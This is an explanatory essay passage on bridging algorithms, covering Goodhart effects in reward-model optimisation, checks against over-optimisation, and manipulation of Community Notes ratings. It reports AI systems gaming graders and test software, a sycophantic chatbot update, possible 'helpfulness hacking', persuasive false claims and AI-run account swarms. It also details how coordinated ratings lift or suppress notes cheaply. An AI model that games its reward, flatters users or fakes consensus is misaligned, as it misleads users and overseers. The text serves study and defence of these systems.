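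A newer experiment (Northwestern University, 2026) compared engagement-based and chronological feeds with one that demoted extremely frequent posters and toxic posts and favoured constructive dialogue. Over two months and about 20 million posts, the third feed cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The drop in exposure mainly shows that the ranker worked as intended. The team's weekly surveys of partisan animosity are a better test of whether it changed people's attitudes.

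### Legitimate conflict and polite language

Ovadya and Thorburn had already raised the concern that bridging could protect an unjust status quo by dampening conflict. Using text classifiers may also reward good manners. Jigsaw's definition of reasoning covers specific or well-reasoned points made "without disrespect or provocation", so a sound argument that provokes people does not fully meet it.

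The weights can make this worse. A wheelchair user's furious but well-argued post against ending the dial-a-ride bus might score 0.9 for reasoning, 0.9 each for moral outrage, alienation and scapegoating, and zero for everything else. The ranker with penalties gives reasoning a weight of 1/6 and each of the three negative attributes a weight of −1/18, so the post's total is zero. A note thanking the council for its hard work might score 0.9 each for respect, compassion and affinity, for a total of 0.45. Removing the penalties would raise the angry post only to 0.15.

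Piccardi and colleagues' model flagged only posts that expressed at least four attitudes, which spared posts that were merely angry, but it still flagged a third of all political posts. A post accusing the other party of corruption and urging voters never to cooperate with it could reach the threshold even if the accusation were true. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker also did not insert posts that were very pessimistic or strongly partisan, which could exclude an accurate but bleak post about climate change.

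Approval scores avoid judging tone directly, but they can push down whole subjects, as Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found with Facebook links on controversial topics. Diverse Approval partly addressed this by replacing political posts with other political posts and keeping them to at least 15 per cent of the feed, so it could not raise its score by filling the feed with non-political posts. A dispute can still disappear from the feed if no post about it appeals to both parties.

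Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. Their choice of outcomes supports this, because they measured hostility, empathy and support for violence instead of agreement on policy. But these outcomes cannot show whether the rankers hid legitimate grievances. Finding out would require data on which subjects and speakers lost attention, and the researchers have left their results on exposure to political posts for a companion study.

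Jia and colleagues, like Ovadya, argue that existing feeds already promote certain values, and they want those values to be explicit and adjustable. This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats engagement ranking as neutral, and the audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues supports it, but it does not settle which conflicts a platform should make less visible. Add News avoids part of this choice by leaving existing posts in place, but its users reported worse experiences.

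Jia and colleagues also found that participants did not see moving posts down or removing them as a threat to free speech. But these participants were reading the feed, and the free speech objection mainly concerns people whose posts lose attention. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74 per cent of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they changed their answers to please the researchers, but it also suggests that users may not notice when a platform hides a dispute from them.

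## How optimisation distorts these measures and how to detect it

A feed ranker, note writer or mediator can do its job worse while its score goes up, even if raters give their honest opinions, people post what they would have posted anyway, and the designers sincerely want a group to deliberate better. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal.

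### Four Goodhart effects

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Selecting drafts for high predicted approval also favours overestimates, so the winning draft tends to be less popular than predicted. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

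Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the disappointment. If $X$ is a draft's real approval, $Z$ is the reward model's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, then on average

$$\text{real advantage} = \text{predicted advantage} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose real approval has a variance of 0.36 and the prediction errors have a variance of 0.09. A draft predicted to score one point above the mean on a seven-point scale will then have a real advantage of 0.8 points on average. For a small group with less data, the model's predictions are less accurate and the error variance might be 0.36. The same predicted advantage would then correspond to a real advantage of only 0.5 points on average.

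Under these assumptions, more optimisation still brings some real improvement. The other three effects can make things worse.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike any in the data used to build the proxy. Cutting one contested sentence from an ordinary draft of a group statement may make the statement more acceptable without making it less useful. A reward model trained on such drafts could learn that fewer contested claims mean higher approval, and then give its highest score to a draft that makes no claims at all. If nobody rated a draft like that, nothing in the data would correct the mistake.

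Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser raises the proxy without changing what made it correlate with the goal. People who respect each other tend to acknowledge each other's points, so acknowledgements in a transcript are a fair sign of respect. A chat assistant that adds "that's an important point" to every message increases the number of acknowledgements without making anyone more respectful.

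Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with different aims, such as a network of accounts that coordinate their ratings to get a note published. Gao and colleagues also count a model that manipulates its own reward as such an agent. They considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this, but that is no longer a safe assumption. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Nathan Lambert describes newer models that exploit graders and test software instead of solving the task.

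### The best-of-n curve

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, also measured how over-optimisation develops. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then used a small model to pick the best of $n$ answers and looked up the winner's score on the large one. That score first rose and then fell, along the curve

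$$\text{true gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers, taken as a whole, differ from what the writing model produces without selection. $\alpha$ sets how much selection helps at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The researchers chose the curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

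The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and assumes that the small reward model's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of $d$.

| Drafts ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Reward model's score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.07 |

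The true gain peaks near 12 drafts and is almost zero at 1,000. Beyond about 1,400 drafts, the selected draft would be worse on average than one picked at random. The reward model's score rises throughout, so a team that watched only that score would keep adding drafts. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two starting slopes (1.2 and 1) as regressional and the later decline as mostly extremal.

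The position of the peak depends entirely on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether the Habermas Machine's 16 drafts are too many. Blair and Larson found no clear gain from more drafts, but they used language models to judge the results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, but moved much further from the original model for the same improvement. The same KL divergence therefore does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

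Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of rating data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model in place of people, and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns diminish quickly either way.

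Aouad and colleagues conclude that the safe distance from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This matters for divided groups, because a platform might have 300,000 comparisons in total but only 600 from a minority. An amount of selection that suits the majority's data could then over-optimise the predictions for the minority. They did not test this, but it follows naturally from their result.

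Selection is even more dangerous when errors are rare but very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates a better item, though less strongly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the top scores come mostly from huge errors, and among the top-scoring items, higher scores go with lower quality. A reward model could have this fault and still look accurate on ordinary drafts.

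Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall when they trained a writing model directly on preferences. Correcting for length did not fix this and may have made it worse. A team whose mediator hedges too much therefore can't count on a hedging penalty to fix the underlying problem.

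These experiments all concern errors in predicting ratings. As Gao and colleagues point out, the experiments don't cover the gap between what raters choose and what people really want, which a better reward model can't close.

### Empty and uniform text

An optimiser can raise the approval of the least satisfied group by finding a proposal everyone can accept, or by removing whatever someone objects to. Removal is usually easier, which is why a platitude about road safety could outscore a workable proposal in the earlier example. Li and colleagues expect note writers trained with RLCF to produce bland notes, but this is still only a prediction.

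Related kinds of training have produced similar faults. Lambert lists stock phrases, hedging, repetition and excessive apology among the signs of over-optimised chat models. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, using scores from a much stronger model in place of a human expert. The average score rose by 39 points on a 100-point scale. With further training, the outputs lost their variety (mode collapse), and the researchers had to stop training early.

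The expert's score was itself the goal in that experiment, so errors in a reward model's predictions did not cause the collapse. It more likely happened because the expert scored each story separately, and a judge who reads one story has no reason to mark it down for resembling 100 others. Scoring group statements has the same weakness, because each group reads only the statements about its own discussion. Members could be fully satisfied with a statement that the system also gives to every other group with a few words changed.

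### Approval of inaccurate text

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Crowd*, studied Community Notes about health and built CrowdNotes+, a system that uses language models to write and improve such notes. It evaluates a note for relevance, then for correctness, and only then for helpfulness. The results of these checks diverged from the verdicts of X's raters by 5.5 per cent for notes rated unhelpful. For notes rated helpful, they diverged by 11.7 per cent on relevance and 14.0 per cent on correctness. Two human experts reviewed the disputed notes and found claims that the cited sources did not support, misreadings of sources, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

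This is direct evidence that people approve some inaccurate notes. If the 14 per cent figure is about right, a model trained on helpful ratings would be rewarded for roughly one faulty note in seven. The researchers' explanation, that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy, is less certain, because raters may not have opened the sources. Distinguishing between these explanations would require showing people the same facts in polished and clumsy prose, and the same prose with true and false facts.

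Li and colleagues fear "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to win high ratings with persuasive but inaccurate notes. They expect the risk to grow as models become able to assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. Nobody has yet shown a note writer learning helpfulness hacking from ratings.

There is good evidence, however, that people would struggle to notice false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems changed opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated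 with the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

A question such as "did you learn something?" is therefore a poor check on accuracy. The experiments are weaker evidence about fact-checking notes, partly because the AI systems were told to persuade. Their advantage also seems to have come from volume, and a short note leaves little room for that. Unconstrained, they wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they had to write messages of about 55 words at human speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The danger looks greater with mediators and chat assistants, because they can write at length and researchers often evaluate them by asking participants how the conversation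 went.

Some AI-written notes are wrong. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a bot's draft note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which has since disappeared. Another bot wrote that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently without accounting for his second term, and raters rejected that note too.

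These errors do not demonstrate helpfulness hacking, because raters approved neither note and there is no sign that the bots learned their mistakes from ratings. The bridging score correctly kept both notes from being published. But the protest note caused harm as a draft, and a score that only determines which notes are published cannot prevent that.

### True notes that fail to win approval

The opposite failure has also occurred. In the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed added the votes for one set of candidates 60 seconds before those for another set, which included Spencer Pratt, a conservative. Posts on X then claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had contained none for Pratt, but he received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

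Renée DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, with links to the county's results and other records, but none of the 60 had reached "helpful" status when she downloaded the data on 10 June. An independent analysis classed nearly all of them as deadlocked rather than short of ratings. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact check.

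The scoring formula can rank a vague note above a correct note that one side dislikes. Suppose 95 per cent of left-leaning raters and 25 per cent of right-leaning raters approve of a correct note, and the two sides are equally far from zero. If the global and rater intercepts again add up to 0.30, the note scores 0.30 before penalties. It would need 45 per cent approval on the right to reach the threshold of 0.40. A vague note that said only that vote counts arrive in batches might win 72 per cent approval on both sides and pass with a score of 0.42.

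DiResta picked this case because the notes had failed, and she does not report how raters of different leanings voted, so her explanation is likely but not proven. Optimisation did not cause the failure. People wrote most of the notes, and accurate notes failed to win approval without any model being trained on the score. But a model trained on that score would get little reward for clearly correcting a partisan rumour. It might learn to write vaguer notes or, if it could choose which posts to write about, to avoid such rumours. A higher publication rate could then hide worse coverage of the claims that most need correcting.

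### Checking the system against people

Standard tests can miss over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the model on examples held back from training. An over-optimised model scores well on those too, because the fault lies in what the score measures. One partial remedy, which Anthropic has used, is to split the ratings in half, train a reward model on each half, optimise against one and evaluate with the other. This reveals errors peculiar to one reward model but not errors that both share, such as favouring fluent but incorrect answers.

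Even the approval of real users can be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Lambert, the benchmarks looked good and users in comparison tests preferred the new version, although expert testers said that it "felt off". No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the model turned out to validate nearly anything people told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

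This is a clear observed case of approval rising while quality fell. The approval came from individuals, so a bridging score might have prevented some of the flattery, since text that flatters one side usually annoys the other, but not flattery that both sides enjoy.

A team that optimises a mediator or a note writer therefore needs measures that its optimiser never uses. A reasonable procedure would have six parts:

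1. Ask fresh human raters from each group. They should be people whose ratings did not train the reward model, and they should compare outputs from several levels of optimisation, such as the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 drafts, without knowing which is which.
2. Check accuracy separately. Fact-checkers verify a random sample of accepted and rejected texts, and the sources they cite, without seeing the approval scores.
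3. Test for specific content. Readers list the proposals or checkable claims in each text and say whether anyone could reasonably disagree with them. They also try to match each statement to the group whose opinions produced it. If they do no better than chance, the statements are interchangeable.
4. Report results for the smallest group separately. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population has about 30 members, so a 70 per cent approval rate carries a margin of error of about 16 points. With 400 members, the margin falls to about 4.5. Small groups need deliberate recruitment.
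5. Follow up after a delay. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI systems' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The members of a group should therefore judge their statement again some weeks later.
6. Fix a stopping rule in advance. The team decides how large a drop in accuracy, specific content or the smallest group's approval will halt the optimisation, and it keeps the last version that passed.

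Suppose that going from 16 to 64 drafts raises the predicted rating of a mediator's statements from 5.6 to 5.9 out of 7, but fresh raters give 5.4 both times. The smallest group's average rating falls from 4.9 to 4.6, and the share of statements with a definite proposal falls from 80 to 55 per cent. The team should go back to 16 drafts, even though the predicted rating is higher with 64.

The checks can also become targets. If developers try 20 versions and keep the one with the best accuracy result, part of that result is luck. If they rewrite the prompt every week until it passes the test for specific content, the system may produce statements that mention a street name but propose nothing. Holding back a final set of raters and topics until the team has chosen a version gives some protection against both problems.

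### Early stopping and renewed feedback

Human checks are slow, so a rule that could stop training without them would be useful. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derived such a rule and tested it in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for a goal. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

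Their explanation is geometric. Someone in a fenced field who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east will move north until she meets a fence that runs two metres east for every metre south. If she then follows the fence eastwards, she still makes some progress towards the north-east, but she is now moving south. A system that optimises a proxy meets similar limits, because it cannot keep improving its behaviour in every direction indefinitely.

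The rule is to stop when progress on the proxy, per unit of change in behaviour, falls below a fraction $\sin\theta$ of its maximum rate. Here $\theta$ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true goal. For the walker, the angle is 45 degrees and the fraction is about 0.71. Her progress drops to about a third of the maximum rate along the fence, so she stops as soon as she reaches the fence.

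The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it stops optimisation as soon as continuing might lower the reward under any plausible version of the true goal. Stopping this early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the limit the rule assumes, and nobody knows the angle between predicted approval and good deliberation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, which brings back some of the human work that the rule was meant to save.

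A common alternative is to penalise the writing model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the true score at any given distance from the original model.

Ye and Benton combine stopping with new feedback. In one version of their method, they train against a reward model for 50 steps, then collect about 100 expert judgements to see whether quality has dropped. If it hasn't, they continue training. If it has, they gather new feedback on the current outputs and update the reward model. The new feedback helps because the old ratings contain little information about the kind of text the model now produces.

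They tested the approach on short stories and on plans for AI safety experiments. Training against an unimproved reward model achieved 8 per cent of the possible gain on stories and 39 per cent on plans. Repeatedly fine-tuning the reward model on new expert feedback achieved about 80 per cent of the gain on stories and all of it on plans. This took up to 20 times fewer expert judgements for stories, and ten times fewer for plans, than training directly on the expert's scores. Putting the feedback into the reward model's instructions, without fine-tuning, achieved at most about 35 per cent of the gain.

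Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores broke down sooner than those that also learned from the expert's written reasoning. This is a good reason for mediators to collect critiques as well as rankings, and for Community Notes to let raters explain their ratings in their own words.

The results may not carry over to divided groups. The "expert" was a stronger language model with one reasonably consistent standard, while a divided group has conflicting standards. If each of the 100 texts needed five raters from each of three groups, a single check would take 1,500 ratings. New feedback also cannot correct a bias that the raters share. If people keep approving fluent errors, each update will train the reward model to favour those errors.

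Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. In their story-writing runs, later updates to the reward model's instructions brought little further improvement. A team that finds its mediator producing empty statements may therefore do better to return to an earlier version than to retrain the current one. It can do this only if it has saved earlier versions and tested them with people during training.

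## Deliberate manipulation of the scores and the defences against it

Some people who rate a note or a comment have a stake in whether it succeeds, and they may coordinate with others or control several accounts. In 2023, Ovadya and Thorburn's list of open questions included which bridging measures best resist such manipulation, and researchers have since begun to answer this for Community Notes. Such manipulation is most serious on open platforms. In a small mediated group, where the organisers know the members, exaggerated preferences are the more likely problem.

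### Why extra votes are not enough

In the earlier example, all 80 people in camp A and four of the 20 in camp B approved of comment P, which proposed 20 mph limits on every residential road. Suppose P's supporters create 100 accounts that vote like camp A and approve of P. The plain average rises from 0.84 to 0.92. Camp A's approval rate was already 100%, so the minimum and the product both stay at 0.20. The fitted line also stays at 0.60, as long as the zero point does not move.

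Twenty accounts that resemble members of camp B would have a much larger effect. Camp B's approval of P would rise from four in 20 to 24 in 40, or 0.60. The minimum would triple, and the fitted line would rise to 0.80, the same as for the more widely acceptable comment Q.

Deliberate manipulation is the remaining weakness of bridging. Polis and Community Notes infer people's viewpoints from their past votes or ratings, so people can feign a viewpoint by building up a misleading record. When coordinated accounts do this to create the appearance of agreement across viewpoints, Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus.

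Faking many viewpoints over a long period used to take a lot of human work. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI to remove much of that work. They describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep separate identities, remember their past behaviour and adapt to the communities they join. Such accounts could make a view seem popular on both sides of a divide. This is mostly a forecast. The human-run Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 reached few people (1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content) and had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

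### How many ratings it takes

Selvam and colleagues measured the weakness using X's public data up to January 2025. In their simulation, 100 coordinated accounts acquired rater factors from about −0.4 to +0.4, much of the range of real raters. They then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each note over the 0.40 threshold, using notes less than two weeks old, whose status X had not yet locked. The table gives the share of these notes that needed fewer than ten.

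| Note's starting score | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7 per cent depends on the accounts being able to occupy any position that real raters hold. The simulated accounts did not spread that far, so 7.0 per cent fits the demonstrated attack better. Not every note in the lower half is false, since a low score can also mean few people have rated it. The zero in the first row is reassuring because it means notes that raters have clearly rejected are hard to rescue.

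Selvam and colleagues estimate that the few ratings needed to lift a suitable note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for the verified phone numbers that X requires. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate notes, so an attacker would have to prepare well in advance.

These figures come from a static simulation of the core formula, without X's other safeguards. It assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. On the real platform, a note that appears attracts more ratings and may soon lose its status, although people will have seen it by then. However, a better-planned attack might need fewer ratings than the simulation did, because the simulation simply added the best available rating at each step.

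Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern there. They know the system well but have an interest in its reputation. Their decision to publish an unflattering result, after X had deployed a new defence, counts in their favour.

### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally increase a note's score. The fitted line shows why. Suppose 50 people, all with a rater factor of −0.5, have rated a note helpful. The model attributes these ratings partly to the note's quality and partly to its appeal to their side, so the line slopes down to the right. With average rater leniency and penalties about as strong as X's, the line's height at a rater factor of zero is 0.27.

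Then someone at −1 rates the note not helpful. If the note had succeeded by appealing to that side, this person should have liked it even more than the others, so the new rating weakens the partisan explanation. The left end of the line drops, which flattens the line and raises its height at zero to 0.32. A "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.28.

This happens only when the existing raters are close together and the new rater is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues call the property arguably undesirable. That seems too mild, since a volunteer who rejects a note does not expect to help it. The note in this example still could not appear on X, because nobody with a positive rater factor has found it helpful.

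### Voting notes down

Suppressing a note takes less pretence than publishing one. A note needs support from both sides to be published, so a group can block it by withholding one side's support, and its members do not have to hide their views.

People have probably manipulated note ratings already. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner also posts on X. In March 2025, a Community Note corrected one of the channel's X posts about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The channel then asked subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later it lost its status. CJR found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another. Notes also lose their status without any campaign, so the timing does not prove that the request caused the change.

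*Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, an investigation by the news site Indicator, describes a more sustained effort during the 2024 UK election. Five accounts voted against 97 per cent of the corrective notes on tweets they wanted to protect, and often posted notes saying that no correction was needed. Notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others tied to the Conservative Party disappeared more often than usual. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts and acknowledges that some of their objections were correct. It suggests this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

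It is difficult to measure how often helpful notes fail, because the real data contain no independent record of which notes are helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating the notes and raters. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true level of helpfulness, generated 1.84 million ratings from 10,750 raters, and ran X's published code on these ratings.

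Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm left 30 to 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished in the baseline case, and more than 80 per cent when raters differed widely in leniency. In a smaller test in which every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3 per cent, so much of the error seems to come from missing ratings.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who consistently marked helpful notes as not helpful. When these bad raters made up about 12 per cent of the total, no helpful notes appeared. X's filter for unreliable raters stopped working at the same point, because the bad raters had shifted the consensus it relies on. In another test, the bad raters targeted only notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20 per cent of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note in the targeted group and left the rest almost unaffected. When raters were polarised and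 chose notes according to the notes' slant, as few as 5 per cent acting in bad faith could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

These percentages refer to all raters. X's data from June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so 5 per cent would be roughly 58,000 accounts, far more than a small conspiracy. The simulated bad raters also recognised every helpful note, which real ones could not do. Indicator cites this study in support of its own findings, but five accounts are far fewer than 5 per cent of X's raters. They could still matter on a single note, because they would supply a tenth of the ratings on a note that had 50.

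### The defences and what they cost

X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated. It can drop their ratings or recalculate scores without them to see which notes change sharply. Selvam and colleagues consider this the safeguard best suited to countering synthetic consensus, because a group's pattern becomes easier to see with each note it supports. The check also covers coordination between note writers and raters, according to a statement from X quoted by Social Media Today. But people who sincerely agree also rate alike. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real grassroots campaigns can look coordinated, and that AI-run accounts can vary their behaviour enough to escape detectors that look for copying.

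A second safeguard recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. If the score falls too low, the note needs more ratings. This limits how much a group can manipulate scores by reusing the same accounts, but it does little against accounts that have rated only a few notes. It can also delay good notes that depend on ratings from the most active volunteers.

Requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of zero is a weak defence against feigned viewpoints, because an attacker whose accounts are spread across the scale meets the requirement automatically. At most, it adds a few ratings to the number the attacker needs. It may also delay an honest note when one side has few active raters.

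The newest defence compares two scores for the same note. People can rate any note they come across, so a group can coordinate its ratings on a note it wants to target. X also asks people for ratings, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone and does not show the note if the two scores differ too much.

Random sampling makes an attack more expensive because the attacker cannot choose which accounts the platform will ask. Suppose X asks a random 1 per cent of eligible raters about a note. If an attacker has ten accounts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none will be sampled. To get ten sampled on average, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts, which raises the estimated cost from about $30 to $3,000. Everyone can still rate freely under this defence.

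The hundredfold increase comes from the researchers' cost model, not from a trial of the deployed filter. An attacker could spread the cost by using the 1,000 accounts on many notes, although this would make them easier to detect. The solicited raters are not a perfect random sample, because they decide whether to respond. A small sample also gives a noisy score, so X will block some good notes by accident if it allows only a small gap between the scores. Allowing a larger gap will let some manipulated notes through.

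Selvam and colleagues discuss other defences that would burden honest users more. Stricter identity checks would shut out some legitimate contributors, and a higher threshold would delay or block more good notes. Any added delay matters because successful notes already take an average of 26 hours to appear, according to a figure cited by Truong and colleagues.

Most of these defences protect against publishing a bad note. For example, the comparison with solicited ratings can keep a note off a post, but it does not restore one that a group has voted down. X has some protection against removal. In some cases, a published note loses its status only if its score falls below 0.39, rather than 0.40, but this is a small margin against determined opponents. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes of one political slant. This would require an independent way to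 judge a note's slant, because the algorithm's estimates can be inaccurate.

They also suggest filtering out raters who consistently undervalue published notes. This might catch organised suppression but, like the existing filter, could also remove sincere dissenters.

### Open code and data

X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. An attacker can easily use them to estimate where accounts and notes stand on the scale. Selvam and colleagues used the same material to find the weakness, and Truong and colleagues used it to test the algorithm under conditions that X had not chosen. Withholding it would make attacks harder to plan, but would also make both kinds of research much harder for outsiders.

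Meta is less open about its defences. On its Community Notes page, updated in September 2026, it answers a question about abuse mainly by describing the bridging requirement itself. That requirement judges agreement only from contributors' rating histories, which people can manipulate by feigning a viewpoint. Meta does impose other conditions, such as an account more than six months old and at least ten ratings before a person's ratings count. According to Selvam and colleagues, the deployed systems have further protections against abuse. But Truong and colleagues could not test Meta's system because the company did not give researchers access to its data or algorithm. Secrecy may deter some attackers, but it leaves users with little evidence that the system is safe.

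### When the manipulated score is also a reward

On X, a manipulated score affects one note at a time, and later raters can correct it. If developers use the ratings to train a note writer, as in RLCF, the error can enter the model and affect notes on posts that the attackers never saw.

Suppose right-leaning raters have given 100 ratings, 20 of them "helpful", to notes that cite a certain unreliable website. Accounts posing as right-leaning raters then add 60 more "helpful" ratings, which raises the approval rate on the right from 20 to 50 per cent. If left-leaning raters approve of these notes 80 per cent of the time and the sides are equally far from zero, the score before penalties rises from 0.50 to 0.65. A reward model trained on this data could learn to associate citing the website with approval across the divide. Reinforcement learning would then favour drafts that cite it, whatever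 the post is about.

Suppression could also distort the writing model's reward. If a group votes down every correction of one politician's claims, the model may learn to avoid such corrections, just as it might if partisans sincerely disagreed about them.

Removing the false accounts would not undo what the model had already learned from their ratings. Developers would have to clean the data, retrain the reward model, and then retrain the note-writing model or return to an earlier version of it. X's comparison with solicited ratings can keep a manipulated note from appearing, but the false ratings can remain in the training data. RLCF would train on individual ratings, so it would need its own filter for false ones.

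Truong and colleagues suggest that using language models to help write notes could make the system more vulnerable to coordination, but they do not test this. Schroeder and colleagues discuss a related danger, in which propagandists flood the web with text so that future models learn from it. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose many duplicate articles and few human readers suggest that it writes for web crawlers. This tactic targets the text used to train a model, whereas false ratings would corrupt the reward for its output.

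None of these studies measures how much manipulated ratings change a trained note writer. Researchers could test this without affecting the live platform. They could add simulated false ratings to a copy of the public data, train one reward model on the altered copy and another on the original, and then use each model to train a note writer. People who don't know which writer produced which note would then compare the notes, including notes on subjects that the false ratings never covered.
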